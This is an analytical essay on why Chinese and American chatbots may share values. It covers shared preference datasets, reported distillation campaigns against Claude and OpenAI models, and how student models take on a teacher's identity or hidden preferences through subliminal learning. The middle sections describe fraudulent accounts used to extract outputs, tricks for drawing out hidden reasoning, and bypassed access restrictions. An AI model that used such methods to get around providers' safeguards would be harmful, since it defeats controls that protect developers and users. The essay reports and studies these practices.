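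Readers' votes on answers at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, are another shared source of judgements. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained WorldPM on about 15 million pairs of answers, treating the one with more net votes as better. They credit the idea to a 2021 paper by researchers at Anthropic. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 2's reward model on about 1.5 million public comparisons, a substantial portion of them from Stack Exchange.

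| Resource | Made by | Who judged the answers | Documented uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mostly Chinese researchers | GPT-4 | Zephyr, Tülu 2, SmolLM2, MiniCPM, Qwen team's experiments |
| HelpSteer2 | Nvidia, United States | Trained annotators | Kunlun's reward models, Qwen team's experiments |
| Skywork-Reward collection | Kunlun, China | ArmoRM, GPT-4 and people | Kunlun's reward models, later research |
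| Stack Exchange votes | The sites' readers | The sites' readers | Anthropic's 2021 research, Llama 2, WorldPM |

None of this shows which preference data DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI or Anthropic use for their current flagship models. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data is the Algorithm* that the developers of most leading models do not disclose their preference pairs. UltraFeedback was free to download, and smaller Chinese models were trained on it, but it would be conjecture to say that DeepSeek's flagship learned from it.

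### How much the preferences have to do with values

Most of this data concerns ordinary requests. Djuhera and colleagues had a Llama model sort the prompts of several preference datasets by task, and requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback and 51% of HelpSteer. Role play, brainstorming, planning and editing each made up only a few per cent. The categories don't separate out moral questions, and a request for information can be about a moral issue such as abortion. Kunlun's collection is more technical, with mathematics and coding making up 46% of its pairs.

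*Value Imprint* (2024) classified the values in three other datasets, including one of human preferences from Anthropic, and found that wisdom, knowledge and information seeking dominated. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing in plain terms how preferred answers differ from rejected ones. Bhatia and colleagues cite both works as evidence that the two answers in a pair seldom differ much in their values.

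UltraFeedback rates answers on four qualities, two of which, honesty and truthfulness, concern knowledge. *MAPES* (2026), which proposes a way to train a model on several values at once, sorted 37,663 of the dataset's answer pairs by the quality on which the two answers differed most. Helpfulness accounted for 38% of these pairs, honesty for 30%, instruction-following for 17% and truthfulness for 15%. Ties went to helpfulness whenever it was among the tied qualities, which inflates its share.

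A shared dataset of this kind might help explain why both blocs' models rank accuracy and other epistemic values near the top, as Ma and colleagues found. It is a poor explanation for their tolerance of casual sex. It is also unlikely to explain the weight they put on preventing harm, because the researchers added no safety conversations. Kunlun's collection is a more likely explanation for that, because 6,709 of its pairs, about 8% of the total, favour refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones that look suspicious.

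AI-labelled data also carries preferences about style. Cui and colleagues warn that AI raters can favour certain answer positions, lengths and styles. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested their preference models against judgements by GPT-4, anonymous internet users and HelpSteer2's trained annotators. Correcting for length, lists, headings and bold type changed the results considerably for the first two groups, but hardly at all for the trained annotators. Training on GPT-4's ratings may therefore make Chinese and American assistants more alike in style but not in moral values.

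In the same study, a model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted human preferences between chatbot answers in 62.9% of cases, against 62.8% for a model trained on votes from the whole site. If votes on mathematics answers teach a model most of what general preference tests measure, those tests can't be measuring much about moral questions such as family, sex or punishment.

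Bhatia and colleagues, however, concluded that UltraFeedback barely changes a model's stances, though some of the changes they measured were not small. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback with three common methods changed a model's average probability of supporting, or staying neutral on, three subjects.

| Subject | Support: PPO | Support: DPO | Support: SimPO | Neutral: PPO | Neutral: DPO | Neutral: SimPO |
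|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The largest of these, 0.27, is not negligible compared with the 0.38 that fine-tuning on WildChat produced on immigration. Neutral answers became less likely in all nine cases, perhaps because GPT-4 rates answers that take a position as more helpful. But under DPO, opposition to immigration and to climate action rose more than support did. The dataset may push models to take a position, but which one depends on the training method and on where the model started.

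### Experiments that change only the preference data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues swapped preference datasets while keeping the rest of the training fixed. They found that the choice of preference data affected performance more than the training method did, and that AI-labelled data with separate ratings for each quality, as in UltraFeedback, worked best.

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the exercise with one Llama and one Qwen model. They gave both the same supervised fine-tuning, then trained copies of each on five preference datasets with identical settings. TuluDPO, from the Allen Institute, gave the best results, raising the average score over 14 tests of ability from 50.1 to 54.0 for Llama and from 56.6 to 59.6 for Qwen. UltraFeedback raised the averages to 51.4 and 58.4.

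These results show that a dataset can improve a Chinese and an American model in similar ways, but not that it makes them more alike. Llama's average was 6.5 points below Qwen's before training on UltraFeedback and 7.0 points below afterwards. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and coding, but almost nothing about values. The closest to a test of values was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Training on UltraFeedback raised Llama's score on it by 3.4 points and Qwen's by 2.3, but the original UltraFeedback dataset contains TruthfulQA's questions, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test.

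Bhatia and colleagues tested their explanation for UltraFeedback's small effect by building 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position, such as favouring immigration, and the other opposed it. DPO raised a small Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 when they marked the supportive answers as better, and raised its probability of opposing immigration by 0.46 when they marked the opposing answers as better. PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model, changed almost nothing. Preference training can therefore shift a model's values considerably if the answers in each pair express different values and the training method allows it.

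Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to the question of agreement between blocs, because they trained Llama, Qwen and the American model OLMo on the same opinions. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. They then made training sets in which a share p of the examples gave the first group's answer and the rest gave the second group's. To see which group a trained model sided with, they counted its matches with each group's majority answers and computed

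agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A model that reproduced the mixture would score p. When they answered directly, all three models leaned towards the majority group more strongly than the training data did. When they reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to p. The models also leaned towards the majority group on questions that the training data didn't cover, though less strongly.

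This is good evidence that shared training data can create value agreement between a Chinese and an American model. The size of the overshoot also depended more on the training method than on the choice of model. But every example in these training sets expressed an opinion on a question that divides Americans, whereas few examples in UltraFeedback do, so the result probably overstates UltraFeedback's effect.

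The same study suggests that preference data comes too late in training to erase most earlier differences. Liu, Xu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to give Llama models various political leanings, then trained them on evenly balanced opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought the models back to the middle, but DPO left them close to the leanings they had been given. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring their Gemma and Llama reward models together on one dimension of value. The paired version of UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training pairs, most of them unrelated to that dimension.

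Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to train a Qwen and a Llama base model on the same preference dataset, train a second copy of each on two different datasets, and give all four the moral surveys. If the first pair agreed more closely than the second, the difference would be an estimate of how much agreement comes from sharing a dataset.

### Private data at the leading companies

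One can object that all this concerns small open models and has little bearing on the flagships in the moral surveys. Leading developers have their own preference data. In 2023, Meta already used about 1.4 million comparisons of its own for Llama 2, alongside public ones. UltraFeedback's answers come from models that are now several generations old, so a company training a flagship in 2026 would have little reason to rely on them. Researchers still use the dataset, but *Ultra-DPO* (2026), for example, trained a Qwen model on it to compare training methods.

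The objection seems right about direct use. OpenAI in particular did not need a Chinese dataset of its own model's judgements, so shared training on UltraFeedback is unlikely to explain agreement between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4's ratings could explain it only if DeepSeek learned from them, or from something derived from them, and OpenAI carried similar judgements over from GPT-4 to its later models.

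Private data is not necessarily independent, however. A company can build a private dataset by paying its own annotators or by having an American model rate answers, and outsiders cannot tell which it did. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe an open collection of about 700,000 pairs in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. If private collections resemble the open ones in this, much of the sharing is hidden. Chinese companies can also obtain American models' judgements through paid interfaces, without using any public dataset.

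Among leading developers, Stack Exchange is a better documented shared source of preferences than UltraFeedback, since Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba have all trained preference models on it. Its votes come from human readers, so agreement that arose this way would not mean that one country's models had copied the other's. But the votes mainly reward clear and correct answers to technical questions, so they are unlikely to have taught either country's models their views on divorce or euthanasia.

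## Chinese training on American models' outputs

Outsiders cannot see Chinese companies' private training data, but American companies can see the requests sent to their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic say that Chinese developers have used such requests to distil American models on a large scale, training their own models on the answers. The American government agrees. If they are right, some of the agreement between Chinese and American models may be the result of copying. The extent depends on what the developers asked for, because training on answers to a million coding requests may affect a model's values less than training on answers to a thousand requests for advice.

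### Copying answers, copying reasoning and grading

Distillation originally meant something more exact than training on another model's answers. The student learned how probable the teacher considered each possible answer. Suppose a teacher, asked whether to forgive a brother's debt, would say yes 70% of the time and no 30%. A student that learns from these probabilities reduces the loss

L = −0.7 log p(yes) − 0.3 log p(no)

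where p is the student's own probability. The loss is lowest when the student also says yes 70% of the time, so a single question conveys the whole split.

Developers can do this with their own models and with openly licensed ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the American industry body Frontier Model Forum, says they can also train the student on the teacher's inner activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outside users of closed models such as Claude can't get the information this requires. A Chinese developer who saw only Claude's text would need about 100 answers to the same question to estimate a 70/30 split to within nine percentage points. Developers instead collect text on many different questions and train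 their models on it in one of several ways.

The simplest method is to copy answers. The developer sends the teacher a list of prompts, saves the replies and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. The student picks up whatever positions the replies take. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, found that fine-tuning small models on GPT-3.5's conversations made them more neutral on immigration. Computer code expresses few positions, so a student trained on copied code picks up few from it.

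A developer can also train the student on the teacher's reasoning, so that it learns the steps the teacher takes to reach an answer. In mathematics these steps are mostly calculations, but on a moral question they would include which considerations the teacher takes into account and which ones decide its answer. American companies hide much of this reasoning, so a developer has to trick the model into revealing it or ask it to reconstruct the steps afterwards.

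When the teacher serves as a grader, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, often against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In the following invented example, a user asks what to do about a colleague who has been padding his expenses to pay for a parent's medical treatment. The student writes three answers, and the teacher scores each one out of 10 on every criterion.

| Student's answer | Accuracy (weight 2) | Regard for those affected (weight 3) | Clear advice (weight 1) | Weighted average |
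|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the colleague | 9 | 4 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Talk to the colleague first | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.3 |
| Keep quiet | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.7 |

Reinforcement learning makes answers that score above the average (here 6.9) more likely and the others less likely, so the student would learn to recommend talking to the colleague first. A different grader might give keeping quiet 10 on the second criterion, regard for those affected, because it protects the sick parent, and give talking first 7. The weighted averages would then be 8.2 for keeping quiet and 7.3 for talking first, and the student would learn to recommend keeping quiet, even though the rubric was the same.

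Grading is probably the most likely of these methods to pass on values when the questions are open-ended, because the developer has the teacher model choose the better answer. The student may never be trained on the teacher's own text, so it could adopt the teacher's judgement without picking up its style. Training on copied advice is almost as likely to pass on values, because fine-tuning can shift a model's stances quickly.

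If a question has a checkable answer, the grader's values hardly matter. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the example of judging whether someone has converted a large program into another programming language with every feature intact. This requires a capable grader but no particular morals. The report also describes developers using American models to clean training data by removing duplicates, errors and low-quality text. This could transfer values too, if the model rates some text as low quality because of the opinions it expresses, but there is little reason to expect a large effect.

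### Anthropic's figures for three companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

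| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on diverse tasks, grading against rubrics, rewrites of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in longer tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

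Most of the volume therefore concerned coding and tool use (operating other software, such as search engines). MiniMax alone accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges. Training on them could have made its models much better at programming with almost no effect on how they answer questions about divorce or euthanasia.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other evidence. But it could see only the requests and Claude's replies, so the claim that the companies trained on the replies is an inference. It is a reasonable one. For instance, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

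DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, but its requests are the most relevant to values. In some, it asked Claude to imagine and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers against rubrics, and Anthropic says this made Claude function as a reward model. Anthropic does not say what the rubrics covered or how many of the 150,000 exchanges involved them. If a third did, that would be 50,000 gradings, nearly as many as the training pairs in the usual version of UltraFeedback. Grading on DeepSeek's scale could therefore matter, but only if much of it concerned values.

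Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably just experimenting. He considers it extremely unlikely that the company used Claude to score answers during live reinforcement learning, because its access was spread over so many accounts. DeepSeek could still have saved Claude's scores and trained its own reward model on them, much as other developers did with GPT-4's ratings. That model could then grade millions of answers without further requests to Claude, so the number of exchanges may understate a grader's influence.

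Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If so, a Chinese company used an American model to make its own model behave less like American ones. Distillation doesn't always bring two models' values closer together, because what the student model learns depends on the developer's instructions as well as on the teacher model.

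### Accusations since February

In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The administration said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so Moonshot could have used its outputs only late in Kimi K3's training, when developers shape an assistant's manner and preferences. Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for the charge, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

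On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies say that, besides coding, DeepSeek sought "coach/assistant capabilities", question answering, legal skills and creative writing, while Alibaba sought customer-service dialogue and the creation of characters. A model that learns from Claude how to coach someone through a problem may well also learn the view of a good life implied by Claude's advice. The advisory gives no figures for these categories, so they could be a large or a tiny part of the total.

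Two of the agencies' claims concern models that Haslett and colleagues tested in their moral surveys. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and that DeepSeek trained V3 on outputs of several American models. These are the most direct official claims that a surveyed Chinese model learned from a surveyed American one.

However, the advisory's dates don't match its list of models. It says that DeepSeek drew on the listed American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, its first well-known reasoning model. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September of that year, after the stated period had ended. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have contributed to the original R1, and later models to updated versions of R1 or V3. The agencies may have merged several campaigns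 into one list, which makes it hard to tell which American model could have influenced which DeepSeek model.

Two days later, Anthropic reported attacks from seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, according to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, about nine times the total it had reported for three companies in February. It said Alibaba was trying to improve its Qwen models.

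Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude. According to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Anthropic watched Moonshot for ten days and counted nearly 300,000 such requests from 5,380 accounts. Claude answered most of them, and Moonshot showed the answers to its customers. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

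MiniMax may have gathered conversations in a similar way. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a reselling service that offers American models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set up the service to collect users' exchanges for training. Conversations with real customers probably cover a wider range of subjects than scripted coding prompts, so training on them might pass on more of the American models' values.

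If Chinese companies pass users' requests on to American models, this could also distort the tests. Someone who gives a moral survey to Kimi's online service might get some answers from Claude, and would then be partly comparing Claude with itself. Researchers can avoid this by running a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines. Nothing indicates that the problem affected the 2025 surveys, but it is a reason for caution about later comparisons that use Chinese companies' online services.

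OpenAI has made similar accusations for longer. Around the time of R1's release, it accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI later told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026) describes a further attempt to extract hidden reasoning, which began in early July. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

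### Denials and interests

After the agencies' advisory, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A spokesperson attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. 林 writes that the commerce ministry also called the charges groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry. Moonshot declined to comment on the claim that it had passed requests to Claude, and DeepSeek did not respond to a question sent outside office hours.

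The accusers have a lot to gain from being believed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, some of which charge much less. Anthropic also argued in its February statement for American restrictions on chip exports to China. It said that China's progress makes these restrictions look ineffective, but that this is misleading because much of the progress comes from American models. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". President Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping were due to meet later that month and were expected to discuss AI.

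The accusers' own record is also mixed. Fortune (2026) reports, alongside Anthropic's complaint, that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic says it uses distillation itself and objects only when developers do it without permission. Chinese companies also have an interest in denying distillation, since admitting it would undermine the official account of self-reliance and could expose them to American penalties.

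These interests are a stronger reason to doubt claims about how important distillation is than to doubt that it happened. Three American agencies and two rival companies describe similar conduct, although they share information and may not be independent. The accusers' interests could also affect what they leave out. A company that wants to show that competitors stole something valuable will talk about coding and reasoning. If the same accounts had also sent thousands of questions about grief or marriage, Anthropic would have had little reason to mention it.

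### How much Chinese progress depends on it

The security agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. CNAS argues more cautiously that companies in such a competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it worked. It adds that some Chinese engineers have spoken of relying on it, and that the research group Epoch AI found that it improved publicly available models on particular tests. CNAS also says that China has a less developed industry for buying training data from human experts.

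Lambert accepts that distillation helps but doubts that it is crucial. He says developers everywhere use text written by AI models to improve their own models, and that buying such text from an American company is a way to get more computing power when chips are scarce. This weakens CNAS's argument from effort, because a company may distil because it is cheap and convenient, even if it could manage without it.

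Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks this is enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. But MiniMax and Moonshot account for nearly all of the total, and Lambert expects the effect on DeepSeek's models to be negligible.

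CNAS also compares the extracted text with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says the extracted text would be far larger than this even if divided among the three companies. However, the companies' shares were very unequal. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

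A more basic objection is that much of the ability of recent models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a problem and learns from which ones succeed. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute. Copied reasoning can give the model a better start, but DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, that reinforcement learning could produce step-by-step reasoning in a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples.

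Lambert's conclusion is convincing for DeepSeek in early 2026. It is less certain for Alibaba, because he wrote before Anthropic reported the 151 million exchanges. If these were as long as he assumed the earlier ones were, they would total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. But Lambert calls quantity a crude measure, since adding a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes a student model worse.

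### From capability to values

This dispute is about capability, so resolving it would not settle how much distillation affects values. Much reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, such as coding and math. Advice, tone and refusals can't be checked this way, so a person or model has to judge them. If an American model does the judging, it could strongly shape the Chinese model's values even if it adds little to its capability.

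Suppose a Chinese company trains an assistant on 5 million problems. Automatic checks grade 4.9 million of them, in mathematics and coding, and Claude grades the other 100,000, which are requests for advice and opinion. Claude then makes every judgement about what counts as good advice, though it grades only 2% of the problems. A researcher who looked only at capability would conclude that distillation barely mattered, because removing Claude's grades would hardly lower the assistant's scores on tests of ability.

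A company could just as well copy 100 million coding sessions from Claude, have its own staff judge all the advice, and end up with a model that programs very well but whose views on family life owe little to Claude. Even then, some of Claude's other traits might pass to the new model along with the code. The published figures don't show which of these cases is closer to what Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek did.

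None of the disclosures measures an effect on values either. CNAS explains that outsiders can't measure even the effect on capability. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model's original training data nor the distilled text. The two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller experiment would be informative about values. Researchers could train copies of one open-weight base model on the same requests for advice, each with a different grader (Claude, a Chinese model or paid Chinese annotators), and then give each copy the moral surveys.

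The timing of these campaigns limits how much they can explain the results of surveys already published. Haslett and colleagues tested no model newer than mid-2025, so the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba in 2026 came too late to affect their results. Their twenty models also included Baichuan2, which a Chinese company released in 2023, before the earliest campaign in the agencies' account. Like the others, it leaned towards American answers. The campaigns that American companies and agencies have described cannot have caused that lean, though Baichuan2 may have learned from earlier GPT outputs that were already circulating online.

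A Chinese model trained on an American model's outputs could pass the American model's judgements on to later models. DeepSeek permits others to train on R1's outputs and has used them to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. If R1 took over some of GPT-4o's judgements, models trained on R1's outputs may have inherited them even if their developers never sent OpenAI a request. Several Chinese models might then agree with GPT-4o because of a single instance of copying, and counting each as separate evidence would overstate the case for independent convergence.

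## What a trained model takes over from its teacher

Most of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures were about coding and tool use. Training on them could bring a Chinese model's values closer to Claude's only if a student model picks up more from its teacher than the content of the answers. Researchers have tested this by training open models on answers about one topic and then asking them about another, such as the model's name, favourite animal, politics or willingness to put people at risk.

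### Models that took on a teacher's name

In July 2026, researchers took 1,000 everyday requests from No Robots, a public dataset of requests and answers written by people. They collected new answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and removed any example that mentioned AI or named a model or company. They then fine-tuned open models separately on each teacher's answers, and on the human answers as a control. Afterwards they asked each model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

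OLMo-3-32B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, called itself Claude in 2.8% of its replies after training on the human answers. That share was 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 54.0% after training on Claude Sonnet 5's. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the share of replies in which OLMo called itself GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect.

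The researchers think that OLMo learned in pretraining what Claude's writing looks like and that its author calls itself Claude. Across nine base models, the effect was stronger in those whose training data ended later, as one would expect if later data contains more AI-written text. The models also tended to name an older, more widely discussed version than the one that taught them.

To separate style from content, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in the broken speech of a cartoon caveman, with no formatting. They then used the rewritten answers to train the three finished assistants that Sonnet 4's original answers had affected most. The rewriting removed nearly all of the effect in two of them. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, claims to be Claude still rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 66 for the original answers, so something in the content mattered there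 too.

### Claude's name with Qwen's positions

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude in 40.3% of its replies after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on the human answers. To check whether the model had also adopted Claude's opinions, the researchers then asked it 20 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, five times each. They sorted the answers into those that asserted the Chinese government's position, refused, gave both sides or criticised China.

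The Claude-trained Qwen still often asserted the Chinese government's position, which Claude and GPT-4o almost never did. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while both American models treated Taiwan's status as complex or contested every time.

A model can therefore take over its teacher's identity without taking over its teacher's positions. A Chinese model that says it is Claude may not have Claude's values, and if the two models agree about punishment or divorce, the shared name doesn't explain why.

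This result does not show that values in general stay the same. The researchers trained one Qwen model once, on everyday requests that had little to do with China. Chinese rules also give Alibaba a reason to train its models deliberately on these subjects, which could make Qwen's positions on them unusually hard to change. Qwen's views on euthanasia or casual sex, which Alibaba has less reason to control, might have moved towards Claude's, but the researchers did not ask about them.

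### AI-written text in pretraining data

If the researchers' explanation is right, OLMo had already learned Claude's style before anyone fine-tuned it on Claude's answers. Its pretraining data contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek, a ratio of almost a thousand to one. A developer who gathers web text therefore collects a lot of material about American assistants, including conversations that users have posted, without querying OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Many of the mentions are presumably in news articles and forum threads, so the count does not measure how much of the data ChatGPT wrote.

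*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was low before late 2022. The models in the 2025 moral surveys were trained on less of this text than today's models are, and Baichuan2, from 2023, can have been trained on very little of it.

This channel doesn't depend on deliberate distillation, and it affects American developers as well as Chinese ones because both collect text from the same web. It makes the widely quoted assistants, above all ChatGPT, a common source for everyone who trains a model later.

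It is less clear whether a model also picks up values from its teacher's text. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon 3 (from Abu Dhabi) on questions from a large American election survey. Instruction tuning moved all three sharply to the left. On the 2022 survey, the tuned models scored around −2.75, while self-described strong Democrats averaged −3.06. The study concludes that post-training introduces this lean or greatly amplifies it.

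That suggests pretraining text isn't enough on its own to produce shared political views, but it could still contribute. OLMo rarely called itself Claude until a little fine-tuning brought the association out. Training a model to write like an assistant might similarly bring out the opinions that web text associates with assistants. One could test this by pretraining two models on the same corpus, one with the AI-written text removed, then giving both the same post-training and political survey.

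### Models that name the wrong maker

Chinese and American models both sometimes claim to be another company's product, so such a claim may not be a reliable sign of distillation, although people often treat it as one. Kimi K3 sometimes says in English that it is Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes says in Chinese that it is DeepSeek. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a case in which Google's Gemini-Pro said in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin. The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked whether it was Claude, typically said yes and added that Anthropic had trained it.

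*STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test whether models stick to their own identity, and found that models that named the wrong maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Widespread distillation from those companies' models would produce this pattern, but so would training on web text that mentions their products far more often than anyone else's.

The OLMo figures show that a model's claim to be GPT is only weak evidence that it learned from GPT's answers. OLMo said it was GPT 70.5% of the time after learning from GPT-4o's answers and 45.5% of the time after learning from human ones. If someone thought these two sources equally likely for a similar model, hearing it say it was GPT would raise the probability that it learned from GPT-4o only from 50% to 61%.

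The same calculation for a claim to be Claude gives 95%, which looks much stronger. However, it assumes that the model learned either from Claude or from people. A developer may instead have used a public dataset that contains Claude's answers, or pretrained on web pages written in Claude's style. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* reports that when a user noticed that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, gave out a link for OpenAI's developers, iFlytek blamed a commonly used dataset. That explanation could have been true, though it may have been an excuse.

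Even if researchers correctly inferred that a model had learned from Claude, they would know little about how much it had learned, since 1,000 everyday answers were enough to change what OLMo called itself. A model that names its maker correctly may also have learned from a rival, because developers can teach a model its own name. Among the ten finished assistants in the July experiment, Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed how they identified themselves.

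### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

A student model can pick up a teacher's preference even from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue lists such as "192, 437, 362". They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction about owls. After the fine-tuning, it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

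*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The paper argues that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that restricts how far training can change a model. Feng and colleagues found that the effect can also occur without this restriction. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student under the tightest restriction named the cat 87% of the time, and a student with no restriction 3% of the time. But unrestricted students also acquired the preference when given far more lists, in one case a million. Companies that distil on a large scale could have that much data.

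Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect largely requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. A simplified version of their theory shows why. Let Δ be the small change to the starting model's parameters that produced the owl-loving teacher, and let J record how strongly each parameter affects the model's output on the lists. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ. A student at the same starting point, trained to reduce the squared difference, takes a first step of

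step = η · JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

Δ · step = η · ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly along the change that made the teacher love owls, even though the lists never mention them. If the student starts from a different model, the same parameter does a different job in each, and nothing guarantees that copying the lists will move the student towards owls.

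*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the student learns to add a fixed direction to its internal activations, and this has the same effect as the teacher's instruction. Such directions carried over between two variants of OLMo 3, but not between models of different families.

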